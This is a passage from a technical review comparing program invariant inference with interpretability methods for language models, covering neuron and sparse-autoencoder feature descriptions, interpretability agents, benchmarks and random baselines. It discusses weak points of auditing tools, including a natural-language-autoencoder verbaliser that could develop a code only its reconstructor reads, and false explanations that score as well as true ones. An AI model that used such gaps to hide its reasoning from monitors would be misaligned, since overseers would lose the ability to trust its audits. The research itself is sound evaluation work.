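The invariant is that either the types do not match or the result is the original object. Daikon reported only that the procedure does not alter `conversionService`, the object it calls to do the conversion. On average, 28% of Oca's invariants call a procedure defined in the project, and Daikon's templates cannot include such calls.

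Evaluating an arbitrary expression can change the program's data or run forever. If adding the checks makes a passing test fail, Oca searches for the invariants responsible and disables them. It also stops runs that hang. It still misses side effects that don't make a test fail.

To measure how many reported invariants were false, Arvan and colleagues took 50 from each of two tools, Oca and Daikon, covering 19 procedures in six large Java projects. One author rewrote Daikon's invariants as Java expressions to hide their origin. The other two judged separately whether each invariant followed from the code and the programmer's intent. They found 9 of Oca's 50 invariants (18%) and 38 of Daikon's 50 (76%) to be false.

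The blinding was imperfect because only Oca could produce invariants that call the project's own procedures. The reviewers disagreed on 11 of the 100 invariants, and a third author settled these. The paper has only three authors, so that person had also prepared the sample and knew where each invariant came from. But even if all 11 decisions had gone the other way, Daikon would still have had 18 more false invariants than Oca.

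The number of candidates explains part of the gap. Suppose Daikon considers 1,000 candidates at one point in a program, 990 of them false, and the tests refute 98% of the false ones. About 20 false statements survive beside 10 true ones, so two-thirds of the output is wrong. If a language model proposes five statements, two of them false, the same tests leave an average of 0.04 false statements beside three true ones, an error rate of about 1%. The observed error rate of 18% suggests that the model's false statements are harder for tests to refute than those generated from templates, presumably because they look plausible in the code.

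Oca also risked overfitting when the model saw recorded values. In one variant, Arvan and colleagues added example inputs and outputs from a test run to the prompt. The model sometimes focused too closely on details of those examples, such as the range of a number. When they added the places where other code calls the procedure, the model sometimes described how those particular callers use the procedure. The class summary worked best, and the final version includes neither addition.

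The researchers also compared the tools on real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of Java programs in which each bug comes with a faulty version, a corrected version and tests that reveal the fault. They inferred invariants from the faulty version without the revealing tests, then ran those tests. A tool exposed the bug if the tests broke one of its invariants and the corrected version never did. In one case, a procedure that adds up squared errors returned a tiny negative number because of rounding. Both tools had inferred that its result is never negative, so both exposed the bug.

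Oca exposed 9 of the 25 bugs and Daikon exposed 4. Most of the difference comes from one project, Collections, where Oca exposed all 5 bugs and Daikon exposed 1. In the other four projects, Oca exposed 4 bugs and Daikon exposed 3. The comparison included only projects on which Daikon could finish within 72 hours, so the results may not extend to larger ones.

### Why error rates for Daikon differ

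Hellendoorn and colleagues had reported a lower error rate for Daikon. Their raters inspected nearly 500 of its pre- and postconditions for 35 procedures from seven large C# projects and judged 30% valid, 40% incorrect and 30% irrelevant to the procedure.

Hellendoorn and colleagues' raters counted doubtful invariants as valid, because they marked an invariant as invalid only if they had convincing evidence against it. Arvan and colleagues' reviewers instead counted doubtful invariants as false, because they accepted an invariant only if it followed from the code and the programmer's intent. The comparison also changes if the 30% of invariants that were irrelevant are excluded, which raises the share of incorrect invariants in the earlier study from 40% to 57% (40/70). A static checker applies a third standard and accepts only what it can prove.

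Program size matters because a procedure in a large system can reach many variables that have little to do with its task. In the C# study, one procedure compares two identifiers, and its only reasonable precondition is that the identifier exists. Daikon found that precondition but also reported eight others, including that the identifier's `_increment` field always equals its `_timestamp` field. Such coincidences are much less likely in a stack with one array and one index.

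Results also depend on the test suite. Nimmer and Ernst found that unit tests, which exercise one part of a program, gave different results from system tests, which run the whole program. Hellendoorn and colleagues doubt that better suites are enough. The projects they studied were already well tested, and they argue that the possible states of a large program are too varied for any realistic suite to capture. If they are right, a tool needs another source of evidence, such as the source code, or a way to construct the missing inputs.

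### Searching for counterexamples

*Feedback-Driven Dynamic Invariant Discovery* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presents iDiscovery, a tool that constructs such inputs using symbolic execution. This technique runs a program with unknowns in place of input values and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. If a path requires p > 3 and p < 10, for example, a constraint solver can find an input that meets both conditions, such as p = 4.

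iDiscovery first runs Daikon and turns each invariant into an assertion, a line of code that fails if the invariant is false. Symbolic execution treats an assertion as another fork in the program. If φ is the condition for reaching assertion a, the solver looks for an input that satisfies

φ ∧ ¬a

which means that the program reaches the assertion and the assertion fails. Any such input is a counterexample. iDiscovery runs the original program on the new inputs, adds the traces to the old ones, and runs Daikon again. It repeats the cycle until the invariants stop changing.

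Their worked example is an aircraft's wheel brake program, which takes a pedal position, p. The program also contains a variable that is always 100, here called r, and one that is always 0, called m. The initial tests use pedal positions from 0 to 5, which together cover every branch of the code that handles the pedal. The invariants about p develop as follows:

| Round | Pedal positions in the tests | Invariants about p |
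|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | r > p; p ≥ 0; m ≤ p |
| After the first search | also −1000 and 100 | r ≥ p |
| After the second search | also 101 | none |

The solver refuted p ≥ 0 with p = −1000, though any negative number would have worked. It refuted r > p with p = 100, the smallest value that could, so Daikon replaced that statement with the weaker r ≥ p. The next search refuted r ≥ p too. Invariants that do not involve p, such as r = 100, survived both searches.

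The initial tests ran all the relevant code but still left three false invariants. Coverage, the usual measure of a test suite, records which parts of a program have run, but not how varied the values were. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in an aircraft collision-avoidance program of about 150 lines. Symbolic execution had generated the initial tests, but iDiscovery still refuted 148 of Daikon's first 207 invariants (71.5%), so overfitting on this scale can occur even with small programs.

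The search can take a long time because one path with m assertions can split into as many as m + 1 paths. In its basic form, iDiscovery exceeded a 20-hour limit on two of the four systems that Zhang and colleagues studied, one of them an Apollo lunar autopilot model of 2,600 lines. They changed it to check each assertion separately and generate at most one counterexample for each. With both changes, the first symbolic execution of the autopilot took 34 seconds instead of more than an hour and a half, and the searches finished for all four systems. When the tool started from random tests instead, it reached a similar final set of invariants, so the search reduces its dependence on the initial test suite.

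Some of the refuted statements may still be useful. A pedal position of −1000 shows that the code will accept a negative number, but not that the brake should ever receive one, so an engineer might want to keep p ≥ 0 as a requirement on whatever part of the aircraft supplies p. The surviving invariants remain unproven when the search ends, because the solver has a time limit and may miss a counterexample.

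Language models now make counterexamples easier to generate. Arvan and colleagues describe work from 2026 by Balestra and colleagues, who used tests written by a language model to check the output of SpecFuzzer, another inference tool. The tests eliminated up to 12% of the invalid statements and raised precision by up to 7%, with no loss of recall. These gains are modest compared with iDiscovery's, although the tools and programs differ.

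### Testing descriptions of neurons

Huang and colleagues soon ran a similar test on the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons that OpenAI published in 2023. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They read each description strictly, testing whether the neuron activates on all strings that fit it and only on those.

For the "all" part, the language model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each description and wrote a sentence containing each one. For the "only" part, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron activated, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the description. In the researchers' manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

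On average, 36% of the predicted activations did not occur (precision 0.64), and half of the actual activations were on strings outside the description (recall 0.50). One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday.

These descriptions were among the best in the collection by OpenAI's own measure. Within the sample, a higher score did not indicate a more accurate description. The correlation between the scores and a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that weakens any correlation, but a user would still have gained nothing by trusting a score of 0.9 more than one of 0.8.

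Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. Suppose a neuron is described as representing years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The experimenter runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and inserts that value while the model processes the sentence about 2023. If the neuron does represent the year, the answer should change to "2001".

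The experimenters applied this intervention to groups of neurons with similar descriptions, using tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions changed the answers about as often as choosing them at random, though neurons described as responding to numbers changed them more often than random ones did. The effects were always much larger when the experimenters ignored the descriptions and chose neurons whose activity matched the relevant words.

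That last result shows that the neurons did affect the answers, so the descriptions had picked out the wrong ones. Neurons may also be too small a unit for the test. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron produced the expected answer, and the groups that did produce it contained hundreds of neurons. A correct description of one neuron could therefore fail the test because many other neurons carry the same information.

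### Near misses

Features of sparse autoencoders are easier to describe than neurons, but their descriptions also fail. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, reports a manual check of the descriptions that EleutherAI's pipeline produced for the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2. Of these descriptions, 38% failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were factually wrong, and some described inputs when the feature was about predicting the output. The 38% also includes descriptions that were correct but unreadable.

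Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, focus on descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature activates only on dates of birth but is described as "dates". A random sentence will rarely expose the error, but a sentence about the date of a battle will, because it fits the description and does not activate the feature. Ma and colleagues therefore look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They report that these sentences reveal biases in existing methods that sentences chosen without regard to similarity did not.

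They also replace the single-phrase description with one that has several components, so that it can describe a feature with more than one meaning. A search procedure refines the description over several rounds. A feature that responds to both birth dates and recipe quantities would need two components, because a single phrase that covered both, such as "numbers in text", would be far too broad. Some of the labels that McCann found on many features, such as "plural nouns", may also be too broad.

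### Supposed reasoning features

An inaccurate description matters more when it names something a safety auditor would want to monitor. Several research groups have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing a model's activity on worked solutions with its activity on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain words such as "wait", "but" and "let" unusually often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features respond to the reasoning or to these words.

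They first selected candidates in the usual way. For each feature, they took its highest activation in each passage and calculated

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

If the means are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, d is 1, conventionally a large difference. The 100 features with the highest d were kept in each of 22 configurations (combinations of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text).

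The next step was to insert the words that most activated a feature into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. Some insertions consisted of three separate tokens, others of short phrases or of tokens with their usual context. The insertions raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration, although a few such words should make little difference to a feature that detects reasoning. These percentages include effects as small as d = 0.2 and use the strongest result from several kinds of insertion. Large effects, with a d of at least 0.8, occurred for 23% to 66% of the candidates in the configurations with the main models.

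The language model Gemini 3 Pro then examined up to 20 of the remaining features in each configuration. For each feature, it proposed a hypothesis about what activated the feature and had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each of two kinds. The first kind was a passage without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of its previous maximum. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the argument but reduced the activation to less than 5% of the maximum. Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal openings such as "We are given".

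Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, the activity on a reasoning passage is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between passages, and is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. An autoencoder's sparsity penalty, λ, shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Suppose a and b are both 1, k − 1 is 100 and λ is 0.6. The cue has a coefficient of 1, which shrinks to 0.7. The rest has the same total size, but its 100 coefficients are typically about 0.1 each, so the penalty removes nearly all of them. According to their theorem, less than 0.3% of the squared size of this part survives on average. The autoencoder keeps the word and loses the reasoning that accompanied it.

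The experiments are strong evidence against calling these features "reasoning features" without further tests. They are weaker evidence about how often the label would mislead in practice, since a search for counterexamples can show that failures exist but does not measure how common they are in ordinary text. The test was also severe, because Gemini had many attempts at each feature. The study did not include a feature known to detect reasoning, so it is unclear whether any feature could pass. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen in this way, because a model might represent reasoning across many features.

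### Too narrow and too broad

Invariants inferred from few runs tend to be too narrow. Daikon reports the strongest statements that its templates allow and its trace does not contradict, such as "the counter is 0" instead of "the counter is at least 0". With few runs, many of these statements remain even though the program can violate them. More runs can only remove or weaken them.

Descriptions tend to err in the other direction, by being too broad. A language model given twenty excerpts about running and swimming can write "verbs of motion", "verbs" or "sport". All three fit, and none of the excerpts rules out the broadest. Daikon also works only from positive examples, the things that the program did, but it reports the tightest statement that fits them, while a language model often gives a familiar category.

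The evidence for this contrast is mixed. The descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested missed half of the activations, whereas descriptions that were only too broad would have had high recall. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a description can be too broad about one and omit another. The descriptions that Paulo and colleagues tested were also too narrow, since they failed on weaker activations. Excessive breadth appears mainly when one checks which texts fit a description but do not activate the feature.

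More varied program runs will eliminate false invariants, but more activating texts won't eliminate a feature description that is too broad, because the description fits all of them. Ruling it out requires texts that don't activate the feature, preferably ones similar to those that do.

A feature's description is too broad if some texts fit it without activating the feature, and too narrow if some texts activate the feature without fitting it. Searching for both kinds of counterexample can correct these errors, both of which were present in the label "reasoning".

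Searching for counterexamples is less conclusive for a network than for a program. iDiscovery's solver derives inputs from the program's own conditions and can sometimes show that no input on a given path will break an assertion. A language model only guesses which texts might refute a description, so it may find none because it guessed badly. Finding a counterexample is also less conclusive. One call with p = −1000 refutes p ≥ 0, but a description may still be usually right after one unexpected activation, so an auditor also needs to measure its error rate on a stated kind of text.

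### When the inputs change

An error rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. With autoencoder features, the description may fail on the new text, and the features themselves may also fit the model's activity less well, because the autoencoder learned them from a particular body of text. Program variables don't have this second problem, since a variable such as `topOfStack` remains the same variable whatever inputs the program receives.

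Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain this geometrically in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. On any body of text, most of a model's activity at a given layer lies along a limited set of directions, and an autoencoder trained on that text learns to reproduce them. A change in the text, such as a switch to another language, rotates these directions, but the autoencoder's dictionary stays fixed and so misses part of the new activity.

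In the simplest case, all the activity lies along one direction and the dictionary covers only that direction. If new text rotates the activity by an angle θ, the dictionary misses a fraction sin²θ of the activity's squared size. It misses a quarter at 30 degrees and everything at 90 degrees. For the general case, Lim and colleagues measure the distance between the directions the model uses on the new text and those the dictionary covers. They prove that the avoidable loss lies between two positive constant multiples of this distance squared, so any mismatch causes some avoidable loss.

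Lim and colleagues' correction rotates the dictionary to match the model's activity on the new text and then adjusts the individual directions. It needs a sample of that text but no labels or retraining. In experiments with several language models, the corrected dictionaries identified the causes of the models' outputs at least as well as dictionaries retrained on the new text. The correction changes each feature's direction but not its activations, and Lim and colleagues warn that this may change the feature's meaning or its effect on the model. An auditor would have to test the feature's description again afterwards, particularly if the description concerns the model's output.

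## Tests with known answers and with nothing to find

None of the supposed reasoning features survived the search for counterexamples, but nobody had shown that a genuine one would. To interpret a result like that, experimenters need a case where they know the right answer in advance, usually because they built it in. They can then check whether the tool finds that answer and whether the test accepts it. They also need a case with nothing to find, such as random numbers in place of a trained component, to check whether the tool reports a pattern anyway. If the tool scores about as high in that case as in real use, a high score is no evidence that it has found anything.

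### Gries's textbook programs

Ernst and colleagues took their first known answers from *The Science of Programming*, a 1981 textbook by David Gries that derives programs from formal specifications. Gries gives each program's preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants (statements that hold on every pass through a loop). Daikon recovered all of those stated formally in chapters 14 and 15. The researchers left out a few programs that Gries described with pictures or informal text.

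One of these programs adds up the first N items of an array B. After runs on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 items, Daikon reported the correct sum, but also that N lies between 7 and 13, which was true only of the tests. When the researchers used arrays with more varied lengths, that statement disappeared and the output matched Gries's list almost exactly.

Daikon also found that N always equals B's length. Ernst and colleagues think Gries should have stated this, although they note that the same code could sum only part of an array. Strict marking against Gries's list would have counted this finding as an error, so even a textbook specification can be an incomplete answer key.

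The programs were very small, and the known answers had some influence on Daikon's templates. In their first account of Daikon, from 1999, Ernst and colleagues write that they began with templates that seemed natural and then added others they "found helpful in analyzing the Gries programs". The perfect recall therefore shows that Daikon can find such invariants once it has suitable templates, but not that its templates would suit programs its builders hadn't studied.

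### Reference state machines

An inferred state machine seems easier to grade, because an expert can write a correct reference machine from the software's documentation. Precision is the share of the inferred machine's sequences that the reference machine also permits, and recall is the share of the reference machine's sequences that the inferred machine permits. A machine with a loop permits infinitely many sequences, so researchers usually sample them. A program walks through the machine at random and, at each state where a sequence may end, stops with a fixed probability.

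Clun, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality*, show how much measured precision depends on the walk's stopping probability. In one example, the reference machine requires event b immediately after the initial event a, while the inferred machine permits any of five events there. Both then permit any of the five for the rest of the sequence. The inferred machine therefore permits 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences of four events, of which 25 are correct. Its precision is 0.2 for this and every other length from two upwards. A walk that always stops at the first opportunity produces only the empty sequence, which both machines permit, so the measured precision is 1.0. As the stopping probability falls, the measured precision drops towards 0.2.

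The same thing happened across 82 pairs of machines. When Clun and colleagues lowered the stopping probability from 0.5 to 0.02, the average walk grew from 2 events to 49. Precision changed by 36 percentage points on average, and recall by 52.

A systematic set of tests can mislead too, because one test may represent a few errors or many. In another example, one faulty machine wrongly rejected 11 sequences of up to ten events and a second wrongly rejected 64, but the second machine had higher recall on a standard test set, 98% against 96%.

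Clun and colleagues instead count every sequence up to a chosen length, using algebra that avoids listing them. If a machine permits any string of 0s and 1s, for example, there are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of each length, and these numbers are the coefficients in the expansion

1 / (1 − 2z) = 1 + 2z + 4z² + 8z³ + …

They derive similar expressions for the sequences that both machines permit and those that only one permits, which gives exact values for precision and recall. The calculation finished within two days for 61 of the 82 pairs. Precision and recall still depended on the maximum sequence length. As it rose from 0 to 200, precision covered the whole range from 0 to 1 for 20 of the 61 pairs, and recall did so for 54.

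Giving every sequence equal weight is also a choice, since a real program produces some sequences far more often than others. Even with a perfect answer key, readers can interpret an accuracy figure only if they know how the experimenters chose the cases. The same is true of a description's detection score, which depends on the mix of texts the judge receives.

### Networks with known parts

Nobody has a reference specification for the parts of a large language model, so researchers build small systems for which they do have one. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, evaluates a tool's open-ended descriptions of black-box functions, which the tool can study only by supplying inputs and reading the outputs. The experimenters know each function, so they can check the description against it. However, because each function is isolated, the benchmark does not test whether a tool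 can work out what a component contributes to a circuit.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for that task, built from 84 small circuits. Each circuit began as a program in RASP, a language designed to match the operations of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A compiler then turned the program into a network. Compiled networks have unnatural weights, so the researchers who built an earlier collection of these circuits had retrained them to resemble ordinary networks while keeping each step of the program in its assigned component. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to their programs and wrote down what each one does.

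One circuit computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a x", its outputs are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. One component marks each "x", and another averages the marks. An agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, and must work out these roles. It records a component's activity, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another. Finally, it assigns each component to one of five role categories, describes the component in words, and states what the whole circuit does.

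| Model running the agent | Correct category | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Two language models graded each description as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. The categories were easier to get right than the descriptions, partly because 72 of the 163 components belong to the same category, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The better models usually proposed reasonable hypotheses, and most failures came later, when they planned incomplete tests or wrote code that didn't run. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code ran without an error.

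These circuits are easier than natural ones because they have fewer than two components on average and because the retraining gave each component a definite role, which a component of an ordinary model may not have. Khan and colleagues also tried a ten-component circuit from Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the components correctly, but its explanations were judged against other researchers' analysis of the circuit.

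Sparse autoencoders did much worse on a test with known answers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activity in a 100-dimensional space by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. They trained four types of autoencoder to recover the list. When all the directions were equally common, three types accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activity but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each input, recovered 99.9%.

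In real models some features are much more common than others. When the artificial directions also differed in how common they were, each of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well even when most of its features are not the ones that generated that activity. The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike those in a real network, but Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

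### Published findings as an answer key

For circuits in ordinary models, the available answers are the ones researchers have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six such circuits, including the one GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence about Mary and John. Another language model compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones, and the agent seemed competitive with the experts.

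Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the GPT-2 circuit, without letting it run any experiments. It listed the heads by number and gave their roles. This knowledge had not been obvious from its earlier work as the agent, because it had not mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, and some of its answers were wrong. Claude could also guess the outline of another circuit that it did not appear to have memorised.

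To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, they mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7. An agent that relied only on memory would have kept its score, so the experiments mattered. Below 0.7, accuracy changed little, either because memory made up for the noise or because the real pattern was still visible through it.

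The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

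Their alternative needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Haklay and colleagues measured the change for every pair of heads in a circuit, then checked whether the heads that an agent had grouped together were more interchangeable with each other than with the rest. The score runs from −1 to 1. For the GPT-2 circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups of the same sizes averaged −0.28. Without the random groups for comparison, a score of 0.03 would look like failure. However, the score depends only on the grouping, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly.

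### Daikon's test for coincidence

The random groups were a control with nothing to find. In Daikon, a calculation serves the same purpose. Suppose a variable x is never 0 in the tests. If x takes r equally likely values, one of which is 0, the chance that a single value is not 0 is 1 − 1/r. For s independent values, the chance that none of them is 0 is

(1 − 1/r)^s

Daikon reported "x is not 0" only if the chance of seeing no zeros by coincidence was below a limit, which Ernst and colleagues set at 1% for their examples. With ten equally likely values, including 0, that chance is 35% after 10 samples, 1.08% after 43 and 0.97% after 44, so Daikon would need 44 samples before reporting the invariant.

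This is the chance of a coincidence if the assumptions hold, which differs from the chance that the invariant is false. If x is 0 in one run out of a thousand, there is a 96% chance that it is never 0 in 44 runs. Daikon may then report the false invariant, because its calculation treats 0 as being as common as any other value.

Repeated samples can also mislead the test, as they did in an early version of Daikon. In the array program, Ernst and colleagues recorded first items between −99 and 96, a range of 196 values, and none was 0. The formula gives a 60% chance of that happening with 100 arrays, so Daikon rightly did not report it at the start of the program. But the program's loop ran 1,107 times over the same arrays, and Daikon counted every pass as a new sample. This lowered the calculated chance to 0.3%, so Daikon reported that the first item is never 0. The researchers later changed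 the tool to count a value again only if the program has set the variable again.

### Testing thousands of candidates

A limit of 1% can let through many false statements when there are many candidates. If Daikon checks 10,000 false statements and each has a 1% chance of passing by coincidence, about 100 will pass. Ernst and colleagues warn that a tool that checks millions of candidates could report thousands of spurious invariants, and they recommend a much lower limit for practical use.

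The simplest correction divides the limit by the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, a limit of 1% becomes one in a million. In the example with ten equally likely values, Daikon would then need 132 samples instead of 44. The extra samples are easy to collect if each is one more call to a procedure. But in a neural network, an effect may be weak and each sample may require an intervention, so such a strict limit can reject most of the genuine findings.

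A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies it to features that a model may need for a task. The experimenter disables a feature on one input after another and keeps a running total of the evidence, called an e-value. The total is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets repeatedly that the feature matters. If the feature doesn't matter, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. This holds however often the experimenter checks the total, so they can safely stop as soon as the evidence looks strong. Stopping an ordinary significance test at that moment produces too many false findings.

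For K candidates and a false discovery limit of α, the procedure looks for the largest number k such that k of the features have e-values of at least

K / (αk)

and accepts those features. Khera tested 89 features on GPT-2's Mary-and-John task with α = 0.05, and six passed, so each had an e-value of at least 89 / (0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. On artificial data with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs. Passing shows that the model needs the feature for the task, but the feature's description could still be wrong.

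### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real models, using baselines in which part of the autoencoder is random. In the fixed-direction baseline, each feature has a random direction that training never changes. In the fixed-trigger baseline, the patterns of activity that activate each feature are set at random. In the near-random baseline, training can adjust the directions, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points (cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

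They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on several standard tests. The interpretability score was a detection score on 50 activating texts and 50 others. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified them. For causal editing, they transferred feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a successful edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

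| Test | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the first two tests. The probing result is the least surprising, because the autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will match a concept by chance.

The other two results are weaker than they look. The 0.73 for causal editing comes from the near-random baseline, while the fixed-direction and fixed-trigger baselines scored between 0.57 and 0.63. With fixed triggers, only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. The near-random baseline also allows considerable learning, so it is not a case with nothing to find. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, 0.8², or 64%, of a direction's squared length comes from its random starting point, and training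 can determine the other 36%. Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because they had noticed that ordinary training also leaves directions near their starting points.

Even the fixed baselines describe the activity of a trained model, so a random feature may respond to a pattern that the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility by using models with random weights, and they reported the result in their title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Such a model has learned nothing, but its input is still ordinary text, and some of the text's structure presumably survives in its activity. A good description of a feature could therefore describe only the text, and nothing the model learned.

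Korznikov and colleagues defend autoencoders against the most sweeping conclusion by presenting their results as a criticism of the tests. They suggest that a new type of autoencoder would have better evidence in its favour if it clearly beat the baselines. Chanin's separate audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports their view of the tests. Chanin examined the scores in SAEBench, the most widely used collection, by repeating them with different random seeds, comparing them with known answers on artificial autoencoders, and checking whether they could distinguish stages of training. Two scores failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The rest were noisier than researchers had assumed, so differences of 0.03 may be too small to measure reliably, whether they favour the trained autoencoder or the baseline.

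### Scores that do not fall

Besides changing the component and keeping the same test, as a random baseline does, one can keep the component and deliberately spoil its description. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) propose two such sanity checks, which make large changes to the labels that record where a concept occurs. They found that many common scores hardly changed in response.

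Suppose a feature activates on 10 of 1,000 texts, and its description fits exactly those 10. One can make the description too broad, so that it also fits 10 others, or too narrow, so that it fits only 5 of the original 10.

| Score | Correct description | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
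| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), falls clearly in both cases. Balanced accuracy, the usual form of the detection score, drops only slightly for the description that is too broad, even though half of that description's predictions are wrong. This is another reason to test such descriptions on near misses instead of random texts.

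### Natural language autoencoders

The same question, whether a wrong description would lower the score, has become important for a method that describes a model's activity directly in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one layer and one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the numbers. If h is the original activity, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activity, the score is

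1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average.

Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text before each token. After this stage the score is about 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser then learns by trial and error, rewarded for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to read them. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier writing style, because otherwise it could develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode. The final scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

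Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score cannot establish that a description is true. They imagine a description that makes two claims, first that the activity occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second claim with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to affect the reconstruction, so a false claim could score as well as a true one. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the activity and see whether the model stops softening bad news.

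*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, supports part of this argument with an experiment on two autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One learned from Claude's ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68. Claude then checked their claims against the text and judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The first autoencoder's share had fallen from 21% during the trial-and-error stage, even as its reconstructions improved.

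A likely explanation, according to the post, is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even in its false summaries, and that word carries much of the information the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the last token, reached 0.67. In another test, Claude's summaries all ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed that sentence within 100 steps, because a sentence that never varies cannot help identify the activity. False claims that vary with the text can help, so training is less likely to remove them.

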